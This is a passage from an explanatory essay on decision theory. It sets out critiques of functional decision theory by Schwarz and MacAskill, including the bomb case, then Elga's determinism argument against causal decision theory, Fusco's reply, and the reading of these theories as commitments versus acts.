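Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT whenever the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would have done in the problem at hand. Yudkowsky's earlier definition left out these hypothetical choices. Schwarz thinks each side can interpret "depends" in its own favour. If correlation counts as dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

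*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill's 2019 essay, gives an example in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases its prediction only on nationality. One-boxers still leave richer on average. But the predictor hasn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. A defender of FDT can say that nationality is like the gene in the chewing-gum problem, which seems a good answer. But it requires deciding what the agent's choice influences before using anyone's winnings as evidence.

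In one of Schwarz's cases, a man must decide whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So under FDT he should have the child and be miserable, whereas a CDT agent in his position would not have one. A defender replied that with a perfect link between the generations, the story leads to an endless series of fathers and nobody could be in this position. Schwarz said that he had meant an imperfect link, and saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents did better. There may be one if we also count the people who would never have been born, but it is hard to say what someone who never exists has lost.

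Schwarz also points out that an agent can get many of the same benefits without a new theory by wanting different things. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in has little to fear from blackmailers. One who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's practically never arise. An agent's success is therefore weaker evidence for its decision theory, since the success may come from its desires.

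Schwarz would rather see general arguments for a theory than a tally of what its followers win. Standard theories have representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on an agent's preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's theorem for CDT can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires that when an agent supposes it performs an act, it treats the act as certain. In the blackmail case, if the agent supposes that FDT says "refuse", then probably no demand arrives and nobody refuses anything.

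### The bomb

MacAskill's main objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent knows the state of the world and exactly what each act will bring, it should choose the act that brings the most utility. He describes a case in which FDT violates this principle.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent. She put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face a predictor again.

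CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay $100. An FDT agent compares the two responses without conditioning on the bomb it can see. If its life is worth V dollars, taking Left costs it V divided by a trillion trillion on average, and taking Right costs about $100. The agent therefore takes Left and burns to death unless V is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

One possible reply to the objection is that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on what the agent does when Left is empty. An updateless agent can then plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The objection therefore works only if the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb, but MacAskill can easily stipulate that.

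Most defenders of FDT accept that version and its result. They say that people disposed to take Left will almost never see a bomb, and they compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But unlike the gambler, who can't take back the bet, this agent can still choose the other box.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* stresses that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, and argues that anyone who accepts this must take one box in Newcomb's problem. But the agent can infer from the shared procedure only what the predictor would have done if the agent were disposed to take Left. A critic can accept that and still ask why it should matter to someone who is looking at the bomb.

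Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral either. It requires Parfit's hitchhiker to keep her money once she is safe, so anyone who thinks she should pay has already rejected it. The bomb is still a stronger case than Gibbard and Harper's visible thousand dollars. Yudkowsky could answer Gibbard and Harper by pointing to who gets rich and setting aside how odd the choice feels, but in the bomb case people object to the outcome itself.

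### Betting on the laws of nature

CDT has difficulties of its own, including one that involves no predictor. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) asks what CDT recommends to someone who thinks the world is probably deterministic. Let D be a particular deterministic theory of physics that this person thinks is probably true. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that she will now raise her hand.

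She may face either of two choices. In the first, she raises her hand to bet that D is true and keeps it down to bet that D is false. She should presumably raise it. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping her hand down. She can't influence what happened in 1900, so by the reasoning for taking both of Newcomb's boxes, she should keep her hand down.

Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can recommend both. These theories, which include EDT and most versions of CDT, value an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging over what might then be true. The proof in outline is:

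1. To recommend betting on D, the theory must make D more likely, supposing she raises her hand, than not-D is, supposing she keeps it down.
2. To recommend keeping her hand down in the other choice, however small the small prize is, the theory must make H no more likely supposing she raises her hand than supposing she doesn't.
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true as well. So supposing she raises it, H is at least as likely as D.
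4. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So supposing she keeps it down, not-D is at least as likely as H.
5. By steps 2 to 4, D is no more likely supposing she raises her hand than not-D is supposing she doesn't, which contradicts step 1.

A causal theorist must therefore give up either one of the two recommendations or this whole way of valuing acts. Elga, a causal theorist, finds none of these options comfortable and doesn't choose between them. Joyce responds to similar cases by saying that if D is true, only one of the acts is really possible, so the agent should consider only the cases where D is false. The agent's decision would then depend on a possibility she thinks unlikely.

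Fusco gives a different answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Elga's proof uses one set of probabilities for both choices, but a CDT agent's probabilities can change as it settles on what to do. In her example, a woman in Hoboken is 75% confident that she will stay there and 25% confident that she will take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. Her expected payoff is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. Deciding to stay makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

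Suppose instead that the predictor paid $20 into her bank account if he expected her to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus. Going is worth $5 more whatever he predicted, so she goes, and becomes more confident that he predicted she would. She began with the same probabilities in both cases but acted on different ones. Fusco argues that the same can happen in Elga's two choices. If the agent faces both at once, their payoffs add up to a single new problem, and CDT isn't committed to giving it two different answers.

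This shows that one person can consistently make both choices, which Elga's proof seemed to rule out. It leaves open whether she should hold the past or the laws fixed when she supposes that she acts differently, but Fusco thinks a causal theorist can give practical advice without settling that. Followers of TDT could more easily reject the second recommendation, since whether a given state of the world leads to a raised hand depends partly on what the agent's computation outputs. But evidential theorists reject it too, so Elga's result challenges CDT without favouring TDT in particular.

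### Commitments and choices

Some people think the two sides of this debate are answering different questions. In their view, CDT or EDT identifies the rational act, while TDT and UDT describe what an agent should have committed itself to do beforehand. Almost everyone agrees that commitments can be useful. So an agent should make one very general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. It would then behave much the same as an FDT agent. In the bomb case it would take Left to keep to its earlier plan, without believing that burning to death is its best option.

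The philosopher Edward McClennen had made a related distinction in the 1980s. Ulysses makes a sacrifice to restrain his future self when he has himself tied to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens. A "resolute" agent carries out its plan without needing to be restrained.

Part of the critics' case fits this reading well. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would have to consider how others respond to its dispositions. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate decides the winner, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. In the same way, taking Right could be the best act even if the best disposition is to take Left. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between judging acts, agents and procedures when they say FDT gets the most utility.

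But the reading doesn't cover everything that TDT and UDT recommend. In counterfactual mugging the agent had no chance to commit, and telling it to act as if it had committed repeats UDT's original advice. The agent also still needs to know which predictions its commitment would have affected. And Yudkowsky didn't think of Gloria as bound by a resolution. He thought it was better not to need one, and she doesn't, because she makes the right choice as soon as she sees the problem.

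To win the argument, defenders of TDT and its successors would have to convince causal theorists that a good reason to be a one-boxer is still a reason to take one box at the moment of choosing, which Rachel denies. Causal theorists would have to persuade their opponents that a theory can be right about every individual choice even if its followers would rather follow another one, and to stop treating one-boxers' winnings as evidence.

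The commitment reading would make it easier for the two sides to agree. Causal theorists would concede that CDT is a poor program to install in an agent that others can predict, which Schwarz already partly accepts. Defenders of FDT would concede that taking Right is the best act for someone who can see the bomb. Many of them would hesitate to concede this, because an agent that believes it will probably take Right, and a good predictor will foresee that.
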